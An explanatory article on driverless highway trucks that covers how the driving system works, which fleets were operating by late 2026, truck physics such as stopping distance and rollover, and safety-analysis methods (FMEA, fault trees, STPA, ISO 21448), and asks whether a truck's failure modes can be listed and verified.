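# Can the failure modes of driverless trucks on open highways be listed and verified?

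## Driverless trucks and what counts as a failure mode

A driverless truck is a heavy goods vehicle, in the United States usually a tractor pulling a long trailer, that carries freight on public roads with nobody driving it. The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all of the driving. Driverless trucks have hauled commercial loads between Texas cities since the spring of 2025. Before a developer removes the driver, it has to show that the truck is acceptably safe, including in situations no engineer thought to list. So it matters what people mean by a truck's "failure modes" and what they would count as having found them all.

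### How the truck drives itself

Many times a second, an ADS senses the surroundings, predicts how they will change, plans a path and controls the truck along it. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how this works on the American developer's trucks.

Driverless trucks use three kinds of sensor. Cameras capture colour and fine detail, such as lane markings and traffic signs. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, and works well in rain and fog. Lidar does much the same with laser light and measures the three-dimensional shape of objects. Aurora's long-range lidar reaches more than 450 metres, or about fifteen seconds of travel at its trucks' cruising speed of 65 miles per hour. Software merges the readings into a single set of objects, each with a position and a speed. Much of this software is machine-learned, meaning that engineers train it on examples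 instead of writing rules for what a car or a pedestrian looks like. A detailed map supplies fixed information, such as the locations of traffic lights and the speed limits.

The prediction step estimates where each moving object will be in a few seconds, for instance whether a car on a slip road will speed up or drop back. The planner then picks a path and a speed. Aurora trains its planner on the behaviour of expert human drivers and constrains it with hand-written rules, such as stopping at red lights, which it calls "invariants". Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. An error early in this chain carries through to the later steps. If the sensing step misses an object, even a perfect planner cannot plan a path around it.

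Developers design each automated driving system for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD Aurora published in 2025 covered public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 miles per hour, by day and by night, including highway work zones and light to medium rain. At launch it excluded sustained winds above 25 miles per hour and gusts above 35. Software blocks routes that leave the ODD. If a storm takes conditions outside the ODD during a trip, the system starts bringing the truck to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a safe place.

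Drivers also do some things besides driving. Driverless trucks on the highway between Dallas and Houston cannot sound their own horns, according to Financial Express, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting.

### Who runs without a driver at the end of 2026

Aurora has logged the most publicly reported driverless miles on highways. It started between Dallas and Houston and passed 100,000 driverless miles in October 2025, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). The total was above 250,000 in January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and above 500,000 by 8 October, according to Financial Express. These miles are far too few to show on their own how often rare crashes happen. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that the network had ten driverless routes by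 July. The longest covers 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours.

That last figure comes from Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, who also reports that Aurora's fleet had 30 trucks in early 2026, ten of them running driverless. Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that on 28 October only a little over 20 new trucks were built and about to join the fleet. The company expected to build 20 a week from early December, which would add about 80 by New Year, so the target looks tight.

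A truck described as driverless may still have a person in it. After the 2025 launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat. According to Lockridge, Aurora said this person only monitored the trip and could help with a breakdown. The newer trucks that Aurora launched in July 2026, built by International, run with both front seats empty, although a roadside-assistance worker may ride in the back on some trips. Supervised miles, during which a trained operator sits ready to take over, do not count as driverless. FreightWaves' *McLane and Aurora launch autonomous hauls in Texas* reports more than 280,000 "autonomous" miles for one pilot project, all of them supervised.

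In the early hours of 29 April 2026, Bot Auto, a Houston company with 12 tractors, sent a truck 231 miles up the same highway with nobody aboard, according to Truck News' *Bot Auto completes humanless commercial truckload delivery*. Bot Auto's *Houston, We Don't Have a Problem* (2026) calls this the first "fully humanless" commercial truckload. The company's founder, Xiaodi Hou, told Fox News that the term means the safety design never requires a human to notice, decide or react within one minute. People may still help after that minute. By August the company was adding remote assistants, according to Guthrie's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (2026).

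Kodiak, a third developer, has had trucks in commercial service with empty cabs since December 2024, but these carry sand to wells on private industrial roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. There were 28 of them in March 2026 (*Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs*). On the highway from Dallas to Laredo, a safety driver still sat behind the wheel this autumn (*Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*). Kodiak wants to finish its safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, before removing the driver, which it planned to do by the end of 2026. On 1 December, Fisher (2026, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*) still described the driverless highway debut as approaching.

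### A shredded tyre in the lane

Suppose a strip of tread from another truck's tyre is lying across the lane at night, flat and about the colour of the road. A driverless truck drives straight over it at 65 miles per hour, and the rubber whips up and tears an air line. Engineers have separate words for the parts of this event that most people would together call "the failure".

A fault is something broken in the truck, such as a dead radar or a blocked washer nozzle that leaves a camera lens dirty, but a failure mode may not involve a fault.

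The hazard is the state of the truck that can lead to harm. Here, the truck is holding its speed towards an object it should slow down for or steer around. Aurora defines hazards as potential sources of harm "observable at the vehicle level". That definition gives a useful test, which this hazard meets because a bystander at the roadside could see it without knowing anything about the software.

The triggering condition is the circumstance on the road that turns a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. Here it is black rubber on dark asphalt at night, and the same weakness might never appear at noon.

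A failure mode is a distinct way in which the truck comes to behave unsafely, whether or not any part is broken. For example, the perception software might mistake a piece of tyre tread on the road for part of the road surface, classify it as a harmless plastic bag, or recognise it correctly but too late. These are three failure modes that lead to the same hazard, so the number of failure modes a truck has depends partly on how finely they are divided. Making the software more sensitive to dark patches may also create a different hazard, in which the truck brakes hard for a streak of fresh tar with a car close behind.

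An edge case is a rare situation that the system must still handle safely. The tyre probably doesn't qualify, because debris is common enough on freight routes that Aurora lists it among the eleven basic competencies its system needs, along with merging and keeping in lane. A tread with a person crouching over it, trying to drag it off the road, comes closer. People often use "edge case" and "triggering condition" interchangeably, but a triggering condition is defined by its effect on the system, however rare or common it is. Low sun on a camera, for example, can be a triggering condition every clear evening.

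### Broken parts and weak designs

Two voluntary international standards divide the safety work by whether a fault causes the hazard. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards caused by an insufficient design, even when nothing is broken.

If the radar lost power just before the truck reached the tread, the problem falls under ISO 26262. Engineers take each function of the vehicle, ask what happens when it malfunctions, estimate the risk and derive safety goals from it. Aurora follows this procedure, which is called Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment. The typical remedies are to detect the fault quickly and to carry a backup component. If every sensor worked as specified and the software still took the tread for asphalt, the problem falls under ISO 21448. A backup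 doesn't help much in this case, because a second copy of the same sensor and software would probably make the same mistake. Someone has to discover the weakness before the developer can change the design or keep the truck away from the conditions that expose it.

The border between the two is not firm, because a part only counts as broken by comparison with a specification. A misaligned lidar has a fault, and Aurora files calibration failures under functional safety. But if a correctly aligned lidar gets too weak a signal back from black rubber, it has no fault. The comparison is even harder for machine-learned perception, because nobody has written a full specification of what a piece of tyre looks like.

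Verification checks that the system meets its written specification, while validation checks that the system, and therefore the specification, is safe in the real world. Suppose the specification requires the truck to detect any object at least 15 centimetres high at a distance of 200 metres in the dark. (These numbers are invented.) Testers set out boxes of that height on a closed track, the truck detects every one, and the system passes verification. But a piece of tyre tread on the road might be only 8 centimetres high. The tests would not reveal this problem, because the mistake is in the specification's 15-centimetre threshold. Developers do not always distinguish verification from validation. Aurora writes that its system's capabilities undergo "verification and validation" to ensure that they meet the initial requirements, which strictly describes only verification.

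### The grid of known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Aurora gives a trucking example for each area.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a disabled vehicle on the shoulder | Area 2: an icy road |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a helicopter landing on the highway | Area 3: a truck carrying wind-turbine blades, if no developer had ever considered one |

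The aim is to shrink the two unsafe areas. Analysis, guided brainstorming, simulation and driving on tracks and roads move scenarios from Area 3 into the known part of the grid. Countermeasures then move those in Area 2 to Area 1. The tyre scenario, for example, might start in Area 3 because nobody has thought about flat black debris in the dark. It would move to Area 2 when a supervised truck ran over a tyre and the operator flagged the event. It would move to Area 1 after the developer retrained the perception software and tested it on many variations of the scene.

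An easier way to deal with Area 2 is to avoid it. Aurora does not send its trucks out on icy roads. Jacobs reports that its first driverless release covered only daytime driving between Dallas and Houston, so for a while the driverless trucks would not encounter the tyre at night. Such restrictions reduce a truck's exposure to a hazard without improving its ability to handle it. They can also fail in practice, because ice can form after the truck has set off.

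Area 3 is the hard part, and Aurora calls it the core challenge. Any example of an unknown scenario stops being unknown once somebody writes it down, and Aurora's trucks have already encountered turbine blades and can respond to them. The helicopter example is less certain than it looks, because Aurora only "anticipates" that its system would track the helicopter as a generic object and drive around it. That is a reasonable guess, but if it is wrong, the helicopter belonged in Area 3 all along, and a developer can't tell the two unknown areas apart.

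The grid also doesn't show how many scenarios remain in an area or how often they occur. A team that has moved a hundred scenarios out of Area 3 can't tell from the grid whether ten remain or a million, or whether those occur once a week or once a century. Any that remain add to the residual risk, which is the risk left after the developer has treated all the known hazards. Scenarios may not stay in Area 1 either, because each new software version could in principle mishandle something that the previous one got right. Aurora issued four major software releases in the first year or so of driverless service.

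### Three meanings of "enumerate"

Aurora describes what its SOTIF analysis produced as "a comprehensive accounting of the triggering conditions" that lead to hazardous behaviour. In the same document, the company concedes that it cannot test every situation its trucks may meet on a real road. Both statements can be true only if a comprehensive accounting is not a list of all situations. To "enumerate" a truck's failure modes can mean at least three things, and whether anyone can do it depends on which is meant.

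1. List every concrete event. The tyre would appear once for each size and position of the tread, each level of light, each speed of the truck and each arrangement of the traffic around it, and the list would have to record whether the truck behaves safely in every one.

2. List a finite set of categories, so that every event falls into at least one of them. "Debris in the lane" is such a category, and the tyre fits whatever its size. The list can be short enough to print on a page. But the fact that an event has a category does not show that the truck can handle it, as the 8-centimetre tread would demonstrate.

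3. Bound the probability of whatever is not on the list. Here nobody needs to have thought of the tyre. The claim would be that all the unlisted ways of failing, taken together, cause a serious crash less than once in some stated number of miles, with some stated degree of confidence.

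## How a heavy truck differs from a car at highway speed

A list of the ways a driverless truck can fail can start with physics, because a loaded truck can go wrong in several ways that a car rarely does. An American tractor-trailer can weigh up to 80,000 pounds, about 36 tonnes. It carries its load high and bends in the middle, and the tractor may pull a different trailer on every trip.

### Stopping distance

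The distance a truck needs to stop has two parts. Until the brakes come on, the truck keeps moving at its full speed v, so in a response time t it covers v·t. Then it slows down. At a constant deceleration a, it takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The total is:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A speed of 65 miles per hour is about 29 metres per second. With a response time of half a second, the formula gives:

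| Vehicle and road | Deceleration | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, dry road | 7 m/s² | 15 m | 60 m | about 75 m |
| Loaded truck, dry road | 4 m/s² | 15 m | 105 m | about 120 m |
| Loaded truck, slippery road | 2 m/s² | 15 m | 210 m | about 225 m |

A heavy truck needs more room to stop than a car because its tyres and brakes cannot slow it as sharply. Weight does not appear in the formula for stopping distance because a heavier truck has more energy to lose but also presses its tyres harder onto the road.

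The 4 m/s² figure is cautious. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, says in *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026) that trucks need 20% to 40% more distance than cars to stop, compared with 60% in the table. That range would fit a truck that slows at roughly 5 m/s². But IIHS adds that the gap grows on wet roads and with poorly maintained brakes, and a safety calculation has to cover trucks with mediocre brakes too.

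### How far the truck can see

The 450-metre range of Aurora's first lidar is twice the slippery-road stopping distance. The newer version reaches 1,000 metres, which Aurora (2026) describes as more than 34 seconds of planning horizon. Aurora shows a conventional lidar with a range of 200 metres, which is plenty for stopping on a dry road. On the slippery road, a truck that first detected a stopped car at 200 metres would still be doing about 22 miles per hour when it reached the car. To stop in time, it would have to start braking from about 61 miles per hour or less.

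All of these ranges assume a clear straight line to the object. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* lists road geometry and weather among the things that make visibility difficult, and the effect of geometry is easy to work out. Over the crest of a hill, the longest line of sight is

S = √(2R) · (√h₁ + √h₂)

where R is the radius of the crest, h₁ the height of the sensor and h₂ the height of the object. Take a crest with a radius of 5,000 metres and a sensor 3 metres above the road. (Both numbers are invented.) The 8-centimetre strip of tyre tread comes into view at about 200 metres. A car driver, whose eyes are only about 1.1 metres up, would not see it until 130 metres, so the truck's height helps. But the 1,000-metre lidar gives no earlier warning here than the 450-metre one. The same happens on a bend with a wall or a line of trees on the inside.

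A stopped car is easier to avoid, because its roof is visible over the same crest from about 290 metres. On the slippery road, that leaves roughly two seconds to spare, provided the software quickly detects that the car isn't moving. Aurora's lidar should help, because it measures speed as well as distance.

Aurora claims a "nine-second head start" for its lidar in reacting to, say, someone in the dark whom a human driver might miss. That helps if the person is standing in an open lane, but not if they step out from behind a parked vehicle 60 metres ahead, because a truck at highway speed cannot stop in that distance. *Prioritizing Safety* (Beuse, 2024) describes two test-track runs in which a mannequin suddenly appeared in the path of an Aurora truck. In one, the truck moved several lanes over. In the other, a vehicle blocked the lane change, so the truck braked and stopped short of the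 mannequin. Beuse gives no speeds or distances, so the runs are little help in judging how late a pedestrian can appear and still be avoided.

The safe speed therefore depends on how much road is visible at that moment. A planner with a good map can slow the truck before a blind crest, but a truck moving very slowly over the crest is a hazard to vehicles approaching from behind.

### Tipping over

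A car that can't stop in time can often swerve. For a truck, the swerve may be worse than the debris.

When a vehicle turns, weight shifts onto its outer wheels. Engineers measure this with the load transfer ratio (LTR):

LTR = |F_left − F_right| / (F_left + F_right)

Here F_left and F_right are the forces with which the left and right wheels press on the road. The ratio is 0 when both sides carry the same weight and 1 when the wheels on one side leave the ground. For a stiff vehicle in a steady turn, it equals 2·h·a_y/(w·g), where h is the height of the centre of mass, w is the distance between the left and right wheels, a_y is the sideways acceleration and g is the acceleration of gravity. The inner wheels lift once a_y reaches g·w/(2h).

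A rigid truck with its wheels 2 metres apart and its centre of mass 2 metres up would tip at a sideways acceleration of about 4.9 m/s². Real trucks tip at a lower acceleration because the suspension and tyres flex and let the load lean outwards. The same calculation gives a typical car a limit above 13 m/s², which is more than its tyres can grip, so on a flat road it slides before it tips.

If a truck moves one lane over, about 3.7 metres, smoothly in two seconds, its sideways acceleration peaks at about 5.8 m/s², which is over the limit. Taking four seconds lowers the peak to a harmless 1.5 m/s², but the truck travels 116 metres in that time. It could have stopped in about that distance on a dry road, so swerving is mostly useful when the truck detects the obstacle early.

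According to IIHS, 47% of the truck occupants killed in 2024 were in trucks that rolled over, compared with 20% of the car occupants killed.

### The trailer, the wind and the load

In a jackknife, the tractor's rear wheels lose their sideways grip, typically under hard braking on a slippery road, and the trailer pushes the tractor round until the two fold together. If the trailer's wheels lose grip instead, the trailer swings out into the next lane. Antilock brakes make both less likely. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the American truck regulator, counted 5,837 large trucks in fatal crashes in 2022 (*Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022*, 2025). Of these, 155 jackknifed, 124 of them only after an earlier event in the crash. Braking hard is the right response to debris, but it can cause a driverless truck to jackknife.

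Crosswind pushes on the whole side of the trailer, and the force grows with the square of the wind speed. An empty trailer is the most vulnerable because it has the same side area as a loaded one but much less weight to hold it down. *Towards Vision Zero* (2025), a dataset of recorded highway accidents, includes one in which a gust tipped over a trailer and the van towing it. A van's trailer is far lighter than a truck's, but the mechanism is the same.

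Loads also move. Pallets slide, and liquid in a half-full tank sloshes to the outside of a bend. This changes the tipping limit, which depends on where the weight is. On a flat exit ramp with a radius of 60 metres, the truck in the calculation above would tip at about 38 miles per hour. If its centre of mass were half a metre lower, it would tip at about 44. A planner with a wrong estimate of the load will also misjudge the safe speed, and cameras on the cab cannot show what is inside the trailer.

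### What the driver used to notice

A blown tyre can pull the truck sideways or break an air line. Beuse reports that an Aurora truck detected a blowout on the test track and stopped on the shoulder.

Brake fade develops more slowly and is harder to notice. Brakes turn motion into heat, and they grip less when they get too hot. On a 6% downhill slope at 55 miles per hour, gravity adds about 500 kilowatts to a fully loaded truck, and the engine, air resistance and the brakes have to absorb all of it to hold the speed. If fade cuts the available deceleration from 4 to 2 m/s², the truck needs 225 metres to stop, even on a dry road.

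Software can measure much of this if the truck has the right sensors. The table lists those measurements beside the cues a person in the cab would have.

| Problem | What software can measure | What a driver notices |
|---|---|---|
| Rollover risk | Speed, sideways acceleration, weight on the axles | The cab leaning |
| Jackknife or trailer swing | Wheel speeds, rate of turn, angle of the trailer | The trailer appearing in a mirror |
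| Crosswind | Drift in the lane, steering correction, forecasts | Buffeting, trees and other trucks swaying |
| Shifted load | A change in lean or axle weight | A thump, or loose straps at the pre-trip inspection |
| Failing tyre | Pressure, vibration | A hum or shimmy, or a worn tread at the inspection |
| Fading brakes | Less deceleration than the system commanded, brake temperature | A hot smell, smoke |

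FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions About What Happens*, an opinion article, argues that experienced drivers often notice faults before the sensors do. They hear a tyre losing pressure, feel a brake pulling to one side, or smell an electrical part before it produces a fault code. The article adds that grime, insects or moisture can degrade a lidar with nobody in the cab to notice. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures for how often drivers catch or miss such problems. Microphones and vibration sensors could pick up some of the same cues without being affected by fatigue, though smell is harder to replace.

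A technician can still inspect a driverless truck at the terminal before each trip, but there is no driver to check it along the way. Federal rules limit a human driver to 11 hours at the wheel, so a lone driver on a 15-hour run like Fort Worth to Phoenix would have to stop, and could then walk round the truck and check the tyres.

### Other drivers

Some of a truck's worst problems come from the cars around it. Suppose a car travelling at the truck's speed cuts in 20 metres ahead and then brakes at 7 m/s². The truck starts braking half a second later at 4 m/s² and hits the car after about three seconds, at a closing speed of around 25 miles per hour. It needed a gap of about 60 metres, because it takes 120 metres to stop and the car takes 60. Developers can use calculations like this to set a rule for safe following distance, but a truck that drops back to restore the gap makes room for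 another car to cut in.

Beuse writes that Aurora often sees drivers cut in and brake hard on Texas highways. In the company's track test, the truck predicted the cut-in and braked in time. The truck has to predict the cut-in because once the car is in the lane, there may not be enough distance left to avoid a collision by braking.

A car joining from a slip road may end up level with the middle of a long trailer just as the slip road runs out, and the truck can neither speed up nor move over quickly. Human truck drivers have large blind areas beside and behind the trailer. Sensors on the sides of the cab can cover much of the area alongside, though the trailer still blocks their view directly behind it. The car driver cannot tell which areas the sensors cover.

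### Which crashes happen most

Crashes involving large trucks killed 5,340 people in the United States in 2024, 70% of them in other vehicles, according to *Large Trucks* (2026) from NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. The most detailed breakdown of how such crashes begin, from FMCSA, covers 2022. FMCSA recorded the critical event as another vehicle entering the truck's lane for 35% of the trucks in fatal crashes, and as another vehicle already in the lane for 27%. The truck's own movement, such as a turn or a lane change, accounted for about 21%, and loss of control for 3%. Investigators recorded a tyre problem for 1% of the trucks and a brake problem for 0.5%.

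Rear-end collisions involved 32% of the trucks in injury crashes and 23% of those in fatal crashes. In fatal crashes between one truck and one passenger vehicle, the passenger vehicle hit the back of the truck 422 times, and the truck hit the back of the passenger vehicle 138 times, so braking unnecessarily is also dangerous. Stopping in the road is dangerous too. NHTSA reports that the truck was stopped in the road in 6.3% of the two-vehicle fatal crashes in 2024, which is relevant to where a driverless truck should stop when it cannot continue.

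These figures cover all roads, and only a quarter of fatal truck crashes happen on interstates. Highways with ramps and a central barrier have few crossing or head-on collisions, so rear-end crashes and sideswipes probably make up a larger share there.

These percentages are a poor basis for ranking a driverless truck's failure modes, because humans were driving the trucks and, as FMCSA notes, the underlying databases contain nothing on causation or fault. For example, an object in the road was the critical event for only 39 trucks in fatal crashes in 2022. Debris may seldom be dangerous, or human drivers may be good at dealing with it, in which case software could do much worse.

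### Car planners in a truck

A planner that drives a car well can drive a truck badly, even if it doesn't hit anything. To measure this, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulation benchmark called nuTruck, described in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planning for Distributed Electric-drive Trucks*. They took traffic scenes recorded from cars on real roads, removed those too tight for a truck, and replaced the car with a simulated truck. Each run lasts up to 15 seconds.

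The simulator calculates the load on every wheel and from it the LTR. A run gets a non-rollover score of 0 if the LTR ever exceeds 0.9, and full marks if it never reaches 0.5. In between, the score falls with the average LTR over the run. The benchmark then multiplies the usual driving score, which covers things like collisions and progress, by the non-rollover score. These are the results, out of 100, with other traffic reacting to the truck:

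| Planner | Driving score | Non-rollover score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-R1, learned from car driving | 72 | 9 | 7 |
| Plan-R1, with a controller that resists rollover | 70 | 62 | 45 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 60 | 29 | 17 |
| CaRL (best variant), trained in the truck simulator | 73 | 93 | 68 |

Miao and colleagues used Plan-R1, which is among the best planners on the original car benchmark, without retraining it. Its paths still avoided collisions, but it took them too fast and too sharply for a tall vehicle. PDM-Closed had a similar problem because it searches for gaps by trying small sideways shifts, and each shift throws weight from one side to the other. Making the controller resist rollover helped a good deal. But the controller then had to depart from the path the planner had checked for collisions, and the truck made less progress in some tight scenes.

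CaRL did best even though its training included no explicit penalty for rollover. Its reward for a comfortable ride seems to have kept its driving smooth, but this only partly protected against rollover, since the risk rose again late in training as the planner learned to drive faster.

These numbers don't carry over directly to a highway truck. The simulated truck is a rigid electric vehicle, so it cannot jackknife. It is 8 metres long and weighs 10.5 tonnes, and its centre of mass is only 1.5 metres up. The researchers checked their model against commercial simulation software, not a real truck. A score near zero means that the load transfer ratio (LTR) crossed a threshold in most runs, but the truck would not necessarily have ended up on its side in all of them.

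The kind of failure does carry over. In these runs, the planner produced a collision-free path and the controller followed it, but the truck was still close to tipping over. The planner and controller would each have passed a test against its own specification.

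## Deriving failures from the system's design

Long before a truck drives itself, its engineers have a diagram of its sensors, computers, software modules, brakes and steering, and the signals that run between them. They can go through this diagram and ask what could go wrong at each point. Three methods are commonly used. One starts from the parts, another from a possible accident, and the third from the commands.

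### Starting from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes one component at a time. Engineers write down each way it can fail and trace the effect upwards until it reaches the road. "Failure mode" is narrower here than elsewhere, because it means a way in which one part or function stops doing its job. Three rows for a truck might look like this:

| Part and failure | Effect inside the truck | Effect on the road | Remedy |
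|---|---|---|---|
| Washer nozzle blocks | Camera lens stays dirty | Truck notices brake lights late | Check image contrast, slow down |
| Wheel-speed sensor sticks | Brake computer misjudges wheel slip | Trailer may swing out under hard braking | Compare with the other wheels |
| Steering motor loses power | Truck cannot follow its path | Truck leaves the lane on a bend | Second motor with its own supply |

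Traditionally, engineers give each row three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe the effect is, how often the failure happens and how hard it is to detect, and then multiply the scores to rank the rows. This ranking can mislead because a deadly failure scored 10 × 2 × 3 and a nuisance scored 3 × 4 × 5 both come to 60.

FMEA covers single broken parts thoroughly. It is weak on combinations of failures, because analysts fill in each row assuming that the rest of the truck works. It is also little help with cases where no part breaks, such as the strip of tyre tread on dark asphalt.

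### Starting from the accident

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a failure back to its causes. Engineers put an unwanted event at the top, such as "the truck does not slow for a stopped car", and ask what could directly cause it. Either no brake command comes, or it comes and the brakes don't act. They join these two causes with an OR gate, since either is enough. Under the second, they might put the failures of two separate brake computers, joined with an AND gate because both have to fail. They keep going until they reach events they can't usefully split.

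The finished fault tree gives the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident, which engineers call minimal cut sets. If a minimal cut set contains only one event, that event alone is enough to cause the accident.

A tree also allows arithmetic. Suppose each brake computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. (The number is invented.) If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability

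0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. But suppose that 1% of failures, perhaps from a shared power surge, take out both computers at once. The probability is then about 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, which is a hundred times worse. The independence assumption matters even more for sensors, because the same road spray can degrade the camera and the lidar together.

Calculating the probability of a failure from a fault tree requires a probability for every event at the bottom of the tree. Manufacturers can supply one for a brake computer failure, but nobody has a comparable figure for the software mistaking a tire tread for asphalt, because that probability depends on what is lying on the road.

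### Starting from the commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Its premise is that a system gets into a dangerous state when a controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one, which can happen without any part breaking.

Suppose a truck is travelling at 65 miles per hour and a car is stopped in its lane. Analysts first name the loss they want to prevent, in this case a crash, and the hazards that could lead to it: the truck hits the car, moves into an occupied lane, leaves the road or tips over. Next they draw the control loop. The planner sends the command "change lane to avoid an obstacle", the controller turns it into steering, the truck moves, and the sensors send the planner new data about the road. The analysts then ask whether the command could be missing, wrong,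 mistimed, cut short or held too long.

| Command | When it is unsafe | A possible cause | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Slippery road, car 150 metres ahead: too close to stop, far enough to steer round | A false radar echo makes the free lane look occupied | Check the echo against the other sensors |
| Wrong lane | A car is alongside the trailer | The planner has stored the length of a shorter trailer | Measure the trailer before departure |
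| Too sharp | The load is high | The planner assumes a low centre of mass | Limit sideways acceleration to suit the load |
| Too early | A car in the next lane has not yet passed | The software overestimates that car's speed | Check the lane again just before steering |
| Too late | Only 80 metres remain, and a gentle lane change takes about 116 | The command waits in a queue | Put a time on every command and discard old ones |
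| Cut short | The trailer is still partly in the old lane | A new detection cancels the manoeuvre | Plan a safe way to abort before starting |
| Held too long | The truck has reached the new lane and keeps turning | The controller misses the "finished" message | Return to lane-keeping when messages stop |

The row for a command that is too sharp would have caught the rollover problem in the nuTruck simulations.

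The requirements also interact. If the truck discards old commands, a late command becomes a missing one, so the truck needs a safe default for when it has no valid command, probably braking in its lane. The analysts then have to ask the same questions about that braking command.

### A study of a highway chauffeur

The most detailed public example on highways concerns a car. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US transport department, applied a forerunner of ISO 21448 to a generic "highway chauffeur". The imagined system uses cameras and radar but no lidar. It steers, brakes and watches the road on divided highways, while a person stays ready to take over when asked. The study involved no simulation or testing.

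The researchers began by describing the system's sensors and nine algorithms, along with their known limits. To find hazards, they used STPA together with a hazard and operability study, which applies prompt words to each function of a system. For the lane-change command, they considered four states of the target lane (clear, or with something beside, behind or ahead of the car) and two of the current lane. Applying six prompt words to each of the eight combinations produced 48 questions for this one command. They then used an algorithm for simplifying logical statements to merge the overlapping answers. For a truck, adding load, road surface and wind with just two values each would raise the number of questions to 384.

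The analysis produced four hazards:

- The car leaves its lane or the road.
- It changes lane into an occupied space.
- It gets stuck between lanes.
- It interferes with a more important safety system, such as emergency braking.

From these, the team derived five safety goals. It then looked for triggering conditions, which it calls triggering events, by going through the known limits of each component and asking what could cause each unsafe command. It used a list of 210 road, weather and traffic variables as a prompt. The team found 81 triggering events, of which 59 come from limits of the system and 22 from how the driver understands and uses it.

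| Source of the 59 system events | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and maps | 20 | A film of water on the radar weakens its signal |
| Algorithms | 35 | The software takes skid marks for lane lines |
| The system as a whole | 4 | Worn tyres keep the car from following its path |

Some of the algorithm events are easy to overlook. Where lane markings are poor, the system might follow a vehicle ahead that is swerving. It might also detect the cab of a truck but not the flatbed trailer behind it.

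The team also proposed 126 countermeasures, but many leave the key number undetermined. One would require the lane-finding software to be right "TBD percent" of the time. An analysis on paper can show that a threshold is needed without showing where to set it.

Becker and colleagues warn that their list is an illustration and does not replace analysis of a real system. A truck developer would have to add a good deal to it. The list was made for a car, and one of the countermeasures keeps the system from switching on if the car is towing a trailer. Rollover is not among the four hazards, and jackknifing appears only as something another vehicle might do. The researchers also assumed that every lane change happens at constant speed, which leaves out braking while swerving, the combination most likely to make a truck jackknife.

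Taking away the driver changes the risk as well. The study suggests comparing the risk from a triggering event with an acceptable limit F:

F ≥ P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄]

P₁ is the probability of meeting the event, and P₂ is the probability that the system does not notice its own mistake. P₃ is the probability that the driver fails to rescue the situation without an alert, and P₄ is the probability that the driver fails despite an alert. In a truck with nobody at the wheel, P₃ is 1 unless another safety system steps in, and P₄ becomes the probability that the truck's automatic fallback fails. The bracket is then at least P₂, however good the fallback is. Unnoticed mistakes therefore matter most, and they are also the hardest to measure.

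The counts depend heavily on scope and on how finely the analysts divide what they count. The team started with two more hazards, both about misuse by the driver, and later reclassified them as kinds of triggering event. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) reports 42 vehicle-level hazards from a similar analysis of a generic city robotaxi. That analysis covered the whole vehicle, even the power windows.

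### A command two and a half minutes old

On 6 April 2022, a truck using TuSimple's driving system was travelling at 65 miles per hour on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, when it suddenly veered left, crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and an engineer were aboard, and nobody was hurt.

According to an internal TuSimple report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the accident happened because someone in the cab had engaged the system without rebooting it properly. The system then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and should have been erased. At 65 miles per hour, a truck covers about 2.7 miles in that time.

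TuSimple blamed human error. In its report to the regulator NHTSA, reproduced in safety researcher Philip Koopman's *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), the company maintained that the automated driving system was not operating. It acknowledged that an uninitialised control unit had turned the steering. Xiaodi Hou, who then ran TuSimple, also blamed the crew for engaging the system too soon, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*.

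Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where Koopman works, told The Wall Street Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the crash. They said the system should not let anyone engage it when it isn't working properly, should ignore commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old, and should never allow so sharp a turn at 65 miles per hour. Their explanation is more convincing than the company's, because people will sometimes skip a step in a procedure, and a truck should be designed so that it doesn't swerve into a barrier when they do.

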